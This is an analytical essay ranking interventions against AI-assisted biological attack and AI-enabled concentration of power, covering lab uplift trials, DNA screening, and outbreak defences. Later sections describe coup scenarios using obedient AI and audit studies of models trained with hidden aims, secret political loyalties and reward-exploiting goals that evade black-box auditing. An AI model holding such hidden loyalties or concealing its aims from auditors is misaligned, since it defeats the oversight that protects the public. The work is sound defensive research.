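In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For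 eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, with a higher completion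 rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

If we use these figures as u, perfect safeguards could remove about 30% of the risk at the central estimate, 62% at the top of the interval and none at the bottom. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured success at one task rather than at an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but a real attacker might have much longer than eight weeks.

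Most of the models in the trial were the leading systems of mid-2025, and the newest arrived only in the last weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' notebooks and conversations to examine where the AI group went wrong. In one task, 56 people seemed to have made the right choices at a planning stage done entirely on a computer, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage might be as high as 41%. Much of the failure that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill came from the planning, where the models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes. The 41% is a ceiling, because the 29 may have been the more able participants. Even so, the trial is weaker evidence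 of a lasting barrier than it first seemed.

Novices gain far more from AI when they work at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Scores on one virology test, compiled in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, fit that explanation, because novices got much less out of the models than the models could do. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%.

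Forecasters have tried to use laboratory results to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the trial. Beforehand, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. On learning the result, they lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey counted accidents as human-caused and defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Respondents put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat trial were to find a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the others.

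If the risk without AI uplift is 0.3%, AI would account for 0.4 of the 0.7 percentage points of total risk, or 57%. So even under a fivefold uplift, perfect safeguards in every AI model would leave 43% of the risk in place. Vaccines and masks act on the risk from all attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI.

The same forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts may be too low, given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models.

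### Developers' thresholds

AI companies have to make similar judgements before each release. Several have set thresholds in advance, so that stricter safeguards apply if a model might give meaningful help towards a biological weapon. Companies tightened safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models provide it.

The 2026 findings are mixed. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written exercises with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though flaws kept even the best plans from being fully workable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus on paper, some with Reflection's Beam model and some with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can already download. Reflection concluded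 that neither gives novices material help, but acknowledges the small sample and one extreme result. The trial was too small to tell the two models apart, so it was also too small to show that neither helps. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

Comparing a new model with one that is already available is a sensible way to decide on a single release. Over a series of releases it becomes misleading, because each model can help an attacker only slightly more than the last while the total increase keeps growing.

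AI companies mostly evaluate their own models. In one exception, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio calls the review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

An outside funder would add little by paying for these safeguards, since a company whose model helped to cause a pandemic would be ruined and so already has a strong reason to build them. Filtering training data may offer more, particularly for open-weight models. Anyone who has a model's weights can often train the refusals away cheaply, but teaching the model knowledge it never had should be harder. Both methods also make models less useful to legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that restricting what a model knows about virology may hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

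### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who has the knowledge still needs the material. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American response since then as "a progression of reactive steps". Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

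The United States tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research must buy any synthetic DNA, and any benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report suspicious orders. NIST will also test the screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

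The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to screen.

Foreign suppliers are the other large gap. China alone has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

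*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, hitting both targets exactly would mean that 72% of suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) catch a dangerous order. That would be a large improvement, but an attacker who knew which suppliers were in the other 28% could order from them, so the targets also include keeping that information hard to find.

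AI may also make screening less accurate. Most systems check whether a sequence resembles a known pathogen, and Gammack warns that AI could redesign a dangerous sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its function. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. Of the 285 designs, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. All 16 were close relatives of natural viruses. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the result to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, asking for that poem, and calling the output original. This evidence suggests that AI does not yet undermine screening but could in the future.

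Few interventions have as much support from the people they would regulate as mandatory DNA synthesis screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes. Senators from both parties back a bill that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

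Given these backers, one more campaigner in Washington would probably add little. Work on better tests, on recognising unfamiliar sequences and on foreign suppliers has fewer sponsors, so extra effort there should make more of a difference.

### Detection, equipment, air and vaccines

If someone releases a contagious pathogen, early detection gives people more time to respond. Todd describes a system that regularly sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and flags anything growing exponentially. Nobody has to know in advance what to look for, so the method could detect an entirely new virus.

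The value of an early warning depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 3, new infections triple with each round of transmission, so a warning two rounds earlier comes when there are a ninth as many new infections.

An alarm only helps if people can act on it, so Todd proposes that governments stockpile protective equipment and give it to essential workers when the alarm comes, to keep food, power and hospitals running. Buildings would already have air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lights. These measures would slow or reverse the outbreak, and rapidly produced mRNA vaccines would then keep it from returning.

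Todd gives no costs for these defences, but we can use the forecasts above to estimate roughly what they might be worth. A 0.2% annual chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If AI-assisted attacks make up a quarter of that risk and a full set of defences would halve the damage, the defences would be worth $250 million a year against this risk alone. They would be worth more if the worst outbreaks cost far more than $1 trillion, or if we also counted accidents and natural pandemics. Refitting buildings worldwide would cost far more than $250 million a year, but sequencing wastewater in major airports and cities might not.

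### Measures that pay only together

Suppose a pathogen has a reproduction number of 3, and three measures are available. Protective equipment cuts transmission by 40%, cleaner air by 35%, and staying at home when ill by 30%. If they act independently, their effects multiply:

> 3 × 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.82

An outbreak dies out when its reproduction number, R, is below 1, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. None of the measures brings R below 1, either alone or in pairs. The table also shows the share of the population, z, that would eventually catch the disease. This share is calculated from the standard equation z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which assumes that everyone is susceptible at the start and that the population mixes evenly.

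| Measures in place | Reproduction number | Eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 94% |
| Equipment | 1.80 | 73% |
| Air | 1.95 | 78% |
| Staying at home | 2.10 | 82% |
| Equipment and air | 1.17 | 28% |
| Equipment and staying at home | 1.26 | 38% |
| Air and staying at home | 1.37 | 48% |
| All three | 0.82 | close to 0% |

Someone who ranks the measures one by one will credit them with preventing 21, 16 and 12 percentage points. These add up to 49, but the three together prevent 94, so the separate estimates miss almost half of the benefit. If each measure costs the same and a rival project at that price would prevent 15 points, someone ranking this way would drop staying at home, which scores only 12, and fund the rival. But with equipment and cleaner air already in place, staying at home would have prevented another 28 points.

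Until an outbreak starts to shrink, earlier measures against it can make later ones more valuable. Rankers usually assume the opposite, that returns diminish. They can correct for this by listing the whole package of measures as a single intervention, with its combined cost and chance of success, alongside any part worth funding alone.

If imperfect compliance reduces each of the three measures to three-quarters of its intended effect, the reproduction number is 1.20 and 31% of people still catch the disease. Even at full effect, the package can stop only pathogens with a reproduction number below about 3.7.

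But a single measure can still be worth having if a vaccine is on the way. With a reproduction number of 3, one case leads to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. Equipment alone reduces that to about 360, and equipment with cleaner air reduces it to about 5. A country that could vaccinate everyone by then would benefit greatly from these measures, even though they would not end the outbreak by themselves. Faster vaccines therefore raise the value of every measure that slows transmission.

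### Is this risk unusually tractable?

Todd calls work on these defences "unusually tractable". The technical case for this is good, because researchers know how filters, masks and vaccines work and can measure the results. A virus also cannot detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, as a deceptive AI system might.

Governments are more likely to fall short, and DNA screening shows how slowly they can act even when conditions are favourable. The White House published a screening framework in April 2024, and a year later an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect only in October 2027. In the meantime, Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* reported on 2 October 2026 that officials had not issued the guidance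 they had promised for a stricter standard due to apply 11 days later. The Senate bill dates from January 2026. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026), and by mid-November NTI was hoping for a law in the next Congress. A later administration could also rewrite the new policy, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties.

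All this happened to screening, which costs little and which much of the affected industry wants. Stockpiles and building work cost far more and have no comparable lobby, so their estimated chance of adoption should be lower. They also need money every year because equipment expires, yet budgets shrink as memories of the last pandemic fade. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

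Open-weight models are a problem mainly at the knowledge and production stages. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and ChinaTalk notes that China's more open AI industry is harder to govern through safeguards in the models. Open release therefore lowers the value of these safeguards and raises the relative value of interventions that come after them, but it doesn't make the whole risk less tractable.

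Physical defences have more troubling limits. Engineered viruses could spread faster than natural ones, and the package above fails against a virus with a reproduction number of 4. Some agents, such as the anthrax mailed in letters in 2001, do not spread between people, so cutting transmission would not save anyone from them. Todd also mentions engineered organisms that might persist in the environment, where masks and filtered buildings would give people only partial protection.

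"Unusually tractable" therefore fits the engineering but overstates how tractable the politics are. Given both, these interventions should be much more likely to succeed than most misalignment research, but their success is far from certain.

### An order for someone who cares only about biological attack

A funder with a few million dollars should probably put DNA screening first. It works whether or not AI helped the attacker, and much of the political work is already done. The money should go to testing screeners, recognising unfamiliar sequences and getting foreign suppliers to screen, rather than to another campaign for the Senate bill.

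Early detection ranks a close second. It is the cheapest physical defence to start, and the stockpiles and vaccines are much less useful without it. Preparation for the other physical defences ranks third. This includes designing better respirators, measuring how much cleaner air reduces infection in real buildings, and writing plans that a government could adopt after a scare. Such work can make the full set of defences cheaper and more likely to be built, even if a small funder can't pay for them all.

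Filtering the training data of open-weight models ranks next. It reduces only the part of the risk that comes from AI, and only until another developer releases an unfiltered model of similar ability. Safeguards in closed models matter, but they rank last for an outside funder because companies will probably pay for them anyway.

A government with billions to spend should make the whole package its first priority, because it can fund all the measures at once and reduce the harm from attacks that are not prevented. It can pass the screening law at the same time for very little money.

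Repeating the laboratory trial with current models is the step most likely to change this order. If 25% of the AI group completed the core sequence and only 5% of the other group did, AI's share of the risk could exceed half. Data filtering and model safeguards would then deserve much more effort, starting with the models that anyone can download. It would matter as much in the other direction if cleaner air failed to reduce infections in real buildings, because the other two measures alone would leave the reproduction number at 1.26 and the outbreak would keep growing.

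## Interventions against AI-enabled concentration of power

Unlike a virus, a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company can sometimes abolish the defences against them. An intervention against concentration of power therefore has to work, be adopted, and stay in place even if the people it constrains try to remove it.

### How a small group could seize control

In the simplest of the three mechanisms in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader. In one scenario, a government buys robots to replace its soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state wants the robots to obey the commander-in-chief, and the military is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first when the two conflict, so some of the robots will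 carry out illegal orders.

A company could make a similar mistake by training an AI engineer to follow every legal instruction. Secretly changing the loyalties of the next AI system may not be illegal, so the AI engineer would do it if an executive asked.

A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors, told the podcast AXRP in August 2025 that passing the loyalty on to military systems might be impossible. A general-purpose AI system would probably not control military drones directly, so it would have to design hundreds of specialised military systems that all ultimately obeyed the chief executive, while contractors and the armed forces checked the designs.

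Exclusive access to the most capable AI could also be enough to seize power. A leading company might run millions of copies of a system that it refused to share, citing security. The few people in charge could use them to design weapons and build them in automated factories, or to hack the military's existing robots. They would not have to defeat the whole army, because small forces can win if the rest of the army stays out of the fight. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

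Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his figure for an AI takeover, but calls the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining a couple of unlikely steps, each with a chance of perhaps 40%, which gives 16% for both. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup. He gave no time frame, so his figure is hard to compare with the forecasts for the other risks.

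### Routes that need no coup

80,000 Hours describes a slower route to concentrated power that involves taxation. Governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but governments would mainly serve the companies.

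In a more extreme version, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI that replaced this labour could collect much of that money. To outgrow everyone else, the company or country would need to start with more than half of the world's output, give up the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. 80,000 Hours considers this scenario speculative.

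Control over information would make every other route to power easier. AI companies could keep their most capable systems secret, and progress might be so fast that only people with the best AI could follow events. Someone seeking power could also use AI to run a separate persuasion campaign for each legislator, offering money and help with re-election. 80,000 Hours thinks these dynamics could be very important but says researchers have studied them less than coups or economic dominance.

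These routes limit what safeguards against coups can achieve. A rule that AI systems must refuse to help with a coup would not stop a company from growing rich legally. If coups made up 60% of the total risk and safeguards removed 80% of that part, they would remove 48% of the total.

### Three classes of mitigation

Forethought sorts its recommendations into three classes:

| Class | Examples | What they make harder |
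|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use | AI systems follow the law, no one person commands enough military AI for a coup, and military AI comes from several developers | Openly using AI to seize power |
| Technical enforcement | Refusals, usage logs, audits for secret loyalties, security against insiders | Breaking the rules in secret |
| Oversight and access for several actors | Disclosure, independent boards, vetoes in contracts, shared access to capable AI | Gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else |

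An AI system told to follow the law still needs a way to interpret unclear laws. If it follows the intentions of a law's author, the author may have meant something that nobody else could find in the text. If it defers to a committee, the committee can use it to seize power. If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test AI systems on huge numbers of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on the systems.

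Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the opposite worry, that AI systems might enforce the law too faithfully. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and an army of law-abiding robots could make such a break impossible. Davidson agreed this was a real danger. When a country automates its army, it also decides, deliberately or not, whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis.

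Technical enforcement has to work against senior insiders who know the system. Help with a coup can look like ordinary lobbying or security research in a single conversation, so Forethought wants companies to log what their AI systems do and look for patterns across many sessions. It also wants different teams to control different stages of training, and several people to review all the code. Companies could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check later that nobody has altered it. Davidson pointed out that security staff usually concentrate on stopping thieves from copying a model, whereas preventing secret loyalties means stopping insiders from editing one.

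He also suggested that companies deposit copies of their models with a trusted outside body. Plotters could not delete those copies, and auditors could examine them years later with better methods. Giving a model a secret loyalty would then be risky even if the model passed every test at first.

Spreading oversight and access among several groups means no group has to trust another. If two companies develop AI separately, each can audit the other's systems, and an army can let one company's AI control a robot while the other's can shut it down. Anyone plotting to seize power would then have to corrupt both. Forethought therefore opposes merging a country's AI development into a single project unless other dangers make this necessary. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could still be safer than the status quo in 2025, when he saw very little constraining the companies, but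 he would prefer several regulated projects. Shared access also increases the danger of misuse, so Forethought would keep military capabilities away from the public and have several government bodies oversee them.

Employees of AI companies can act without waiting for a new rule. Davidson encourages them to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on evidence that nobody could secretly make their company's models loyal to a particular person or group. He is more wary of employees secretly altering a model to prevent a coup, because this closely resembles what a plotter would do.

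### Model specifications and contracts

Forethought calls model specifications and government contracts for buying AI especially tractable ways of setting rules. A model specification is a document in which a developer states how its AI systems should behave, and which it then uses to train them.

Both build on existing practice. Developers already write model specifications and train their systems to follow them, so adding a clause against helping with coups requires no new institution. Good training would also make the clause partly self-enforcing, because the system would refuse to help with a coup. The clause should also cover the AI systems that do the company's own research. Forethought wants these systems to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or bypass security.

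In a contract with the government, an AI company can limit how officials use its AI, and the government can demand audits and security in return. Neither can change the terms alone, so a contract is harder to remove than a company policy. Forethought thinks contracts could address a significant part of the risk.

Companies' bargaining power limits what these contract terms can achieve. Davidson thinks a few competing companies could be in a weak position if a head of state demanded AI without safeguards. A government that disliked one company's terms could let the contract expire and buy from a rival, so the terms would give much more protection if every leading company insisted on similar ones.

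### Will the safeguards last?

Laws are harder to pass than company policies, but also harder to undo. Suppose a law has a 10% chance of passing and, if passed, a 90% chance of surviving until somebody tries to seize power. A similar company policy has a 60% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 20% chance of surviving that long.

> law: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%
>
> company policy: 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%

If the law and the policy would work equally well and cost the same to promote, the policy's expected benefit is a third larger, even though the policy will probably not last. The law would be better if its chance of passing rose above 13.3%, if the policy's chance of surviving fell below 15%, or if the law would remove over a third more of the risk than the policy, which is plausible because a law can bind every company. Either one could cost less to promote. If campaigning for the law cost twice as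 much as promoting the policy, the policy would do about 2.7 times as much good per dollar.

Most policies survive for years when nobody powerful wants to remove them, but that is weak evidence that they would survive an attempt to seize power. Forethought gives several reasons to think safeguards could still help.

Safeguards may last partly because removing them is politically difficult. Legislators who receive information about AI companies, or board members who can veto a decision, lose power when a safeguard is removed, so they may resist. Leaders also need an excuse to remove a safeguard, which is harder to find if it barely slows anyone's work. Research on making security less burdensome can therefore make it more likely to last as well as more likely to be adopted.

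Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who would take power if it were easily available but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. The next table assumes that 60% of would-be usurpers are opportunists and splits the survival figures above between opportunists and determined leaders.

| | Law | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 10% | 60% |
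| Survives a determined leader | 75% | 5% |
| Survives an opportunist | 100% | 30% |
| In place against a determined leader | 7.5% | 3% |
| In place against an opportunist | 10% | 18% |
| **Weighted average** | **9%** | **12%** |

The law is two and a half times as likely as the policy to be in place against a determined leader, but only a little over half as likely against an opportunist. With these figures, the policy is better overall only if opportunists make up more than 36% of would-be usurpers. Nobody has measured that share, and Forethought presents its view of opportunists as a hope.

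Its last argument is that powerful people don't know which of them would win a struggle for control, so almost all of them should prefer rules that stop anyone from winning. This argument weakens once one company or country has a clear lead, so rules that need broad agreement are easier to establish early, while several have similar capabilities. The argument is also weaker for a sitting head of state, who may already expect to win.

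A contract might fall between the law and the policy in its chances of being adopted and of surviving. If those chances were 30% and 50%, it would have a 15% chance of being in place, higher than either of the other two. The three can also support one another, since legislators may find it easier to require something that companies already do.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

Audits matter because a model could follow its published specification perfectly until it acted disloyally. Researchers test auditing methods by giving models hidden aims and asking auditors to find them. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it.

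*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that the test could be repeated many times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

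| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| With the best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI system to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined a model's internal computations did less well, partly because the investigator used their results poorly. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation. The investigator ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might do better.

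But the test was easier than a real audit in other ways. The investigator knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor who reported ten hidden behaviours in a model that had none would soon lose credibility. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

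Hidden objectives appear harder to detect than 80,000 Hours suggested, at least for auditors with limited access. Its article described the demonstrations then available as very basic and easy to detect. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, later studied small models that favoured a particular politician only in certain kinds of conversation. Their auditors could only prompt the models and read the output. Using five types of prompt, auditors who did not know which politician a model served detected nothing in about 3,000 responses. They still detected nothing when they knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty.

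Knowing which politician the model was loyal to helped a little, with between 0% and 17% of responses revealing the loyalty, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The rate was at most 3% for models trained on a smaller share of tampered examples. Low rates can still be useful to an auditor who collects many responses. If 10% of responses reveal the loyalty and each is independent, 30 responses have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. But the researchers repeated only ten prompts of each type, so their responses were not independent.

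Auditors could test each suspect in turn, but testing 20 suspects with 50 possible triggers, and running 20 automated audits for each combination, would take 20,000 audits. For a coup, the list of suspects might be fairly short, because executives and senior officials are the most likely beneficiaries. False alarms would remain a problem. When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor both the politician and the trigger, one model that nobody had tampered with still appeared loyal to the politician in 70% of its audits.

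Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random samples from each dataset and scored them from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were. When one sample in eight was part of the tampering, five of the seven samples that received the top score were real cases of it. When only one in 32 was, one of the three top-scoring samples was a real case. These numbers are small, but one real case is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data.

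This result supports Forethought's advice that auditors should see a model's internals, its training data, and ideally the code and records behind them. A guilty executive would most want to refuse this access or hand over a doctored copy, so audits depend on security measures that preserve a complete record of training. Companies have been cautious about giving access even to friendly evaluators, as OpenAI was with Apollo Research.

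If the hypothetical audit for secret loyalties had a 22% chance of working, the rate investigators achieved on the hardest models, instead of 50%, its overall chance of success would fall from 10% to 4.4%. Better access could raise that figure, but nobody has yet shown by how much against a capable insider.

Davidson considers this research very neglected. Most work on hidden aims studies models that become misaligned by accident, but a human plotter could learn which tests auditors use and train a model to pass them. He wants researchers to establish how much access auditors need to detect hidden aims reliably, so that companies can organise their training accordingly. Governments may eventually pay for assurance that models have no hidden aims, since they will not want to put AI into their armed forces without it, but they could start too late.

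### A small field that could do harm

A few dozen people work on AI-enabled concentration of power, only some of them full time. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. It finds it hard to judge how tractable the problem is because hardly anyone has tried anything. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are already powerful, and some technical measures look achievable. But the economic forces concentrating power may be too strong to stop, and people seeking power may hide what they are doing.

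This assessment is not independent of Forethought's, because Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, also co-wrote the coup report. People ranking interventions in such a small field should not treat agreement between organisations as separate confirmation.

80,000 Hours advises most people not to work on the problem directly yet, partly because badly executed plans could backfire. Publicity about coups could give ambitious people ideas, provoke opposition from those who stand to gain, or lead people to seize power because they think others are about to. An intervention may also reduce one risk while raising another. Suppose stricter government oversight cuts the chance that a company seizes power from 4% to 2%, but raises the chance that officials do from 4% to 5%. The total risk then falls by one percentage point, which is half the reduction in the risk from companies.

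These dangers vary with the type of work. Audits and transparency are of little use to a plotter, but a detailed plan of how a coup might succeed could be very useful. Davidson still wants more detailed study of how coups could happen because it can reveal new defences, and such study gave him the idea of depositing copies of models. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing the defences and limiting who sees the most usable details of an attack, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check their reasoning.

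80,000 Hours sees promising work for people with good judgement and well-placed colleagues. Its suggestions include building AI that follows the law, auditing AI systems and protecting them against tampering, developing policies that distribute power over AI, and building AI tools that help citizens understand events and coordinate.

### An order for someone who cares only about concentration of power

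An outside funder with a few million dollars should probably prioritize research on detecting deliberate secret loyalties, focusing on training data, internal access and records that insiders can't alter. Current methods are weak, but few people are working on better ones and companies have little immediate reason to pay for them. The research is also hard to misuse, and nobody can easily withdraw a published method, even if a company later refuses to use it.

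Contract terms rank a close second. A small team of lawyers and technical experts could draft terms for several companies to use, and a signed contract is harder to back out of than a promise. Contracts rank below detection mainly because governments may refuse limits on their own conduct. Clauses in model specifications rank third. They take even less work and could stop opportunists, but a company can change them on its own, and they offer little assurance while auditors cannot tell a loyal model from a disloyal one.

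Laws on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers rank fourth for this funder because a few million dollars may not make them much more likely to pass. They would rank higher if a bill already had strong support. Policies to spread capable AI and computing power more widely rank fifth. They do more than the other options to counter economic routes to power, but they are expensive, and it is harder to predict who would gain from them. AI tools for citizens rank last only because there is little evidence about how much they would help.

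An official who buys AI for a government should start with contracts, because they can write the terms themselves. A security engineer at an AI company should start by protecting against unauthorised edits. If a country began to merge its AI companies into one project, everyone who could influence the project's design should make limits on it their first priority, because soon no rival company would be able to audit it.

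## When reducing one risk changes another

Each of the three rankings so far covers a single risk, so it leaves out effects on the other two. For example, publishing a model's weights may make a monopoly less likely but a biological attack more likely, and the added risk of an attack could be large enough to make the release harmful overall.

### Adding gains and losses

For someone who cares about all three risks, the payoff becomes a sum with three terms:

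> net payoff = (fall in misalignment risk × badness of an AI takeover)
>
> + (fall in biological risk × badness of an attack)
>
> + (fall in concentration risk × badness of a seizure of power)

The falls in risk are in percentage points, and a fall is negative if the intervention raises that risk. The three measures of badness must use the same scale.

Leverage is still expected payoff divided by cost, but each term in the payoff now needs its own probability instead of one chance of success for the whole. An intervention can fail to reduce the risk it targets and still change other risks. If a company publishes its model's weights to weaken a monopoly and the monopoly survives, a terrorist can still download the model.

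The table gives the likely sign of each term for five interventions. A plus means that the intervention lowers the risk.

| Intervention | Misalignment | Biological attack | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of model weights | Unclear: outsiders can study the model, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be misaligned | Minus: users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do | Plus: more people have capable AI that no company can take away |
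| A single centralised AI project | Unclear: less racing between Western companies, perhaps more with China | Plus: probably harder for thieves to steal a model | Minus: no comparable rival can audit the project or compete with it |
| Stronger security at developers | Plus: a misaligned system has more trouble copying itself out, and a leader safe from theft can afford to slow down | Plus: attackers can't misuse a model they can't steal | Unclear: it can stop insiders from tampering, but it also protects the leader's advantage |
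| Outside audits with disclosure | Plus: auditors may find aims that nobody intended | Plus: testers may find weak safeguards before release | Plus: auditors may find secret loyalties, and outsiders learn who has dangerous capabilities |
| A slowdown | Plus: researchers have more time | Plus: governments have more time to build defences | Plus: institutions have more time to respond |

The slowdown row draws on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which argues that racing raises all three risks because reducing any of them takes time and investment. But the row's signs apply to a slowdown that everyone joins. If only the leading closed companies slowed down, open-weight developers would keep going, and governments would gain little time to prepare for biological attack. A slowdown that one government enforced alone could also give that government a dangerous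 degree of control over AI.

### A single project

Some proposals would merge advanced AI development in the West into one project. The project would have no Western competitor to race against, so it might take more care over safety. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because governments could also reduce racing between several companies by regulating them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since rivals scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

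Pooling Western computing power could either ease or intensify the race with China. It might give the United States a longer lead, which the country could use to pause when AI approaches superhuman ability. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal the model weights. And a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find a pause hard to justify to voters.

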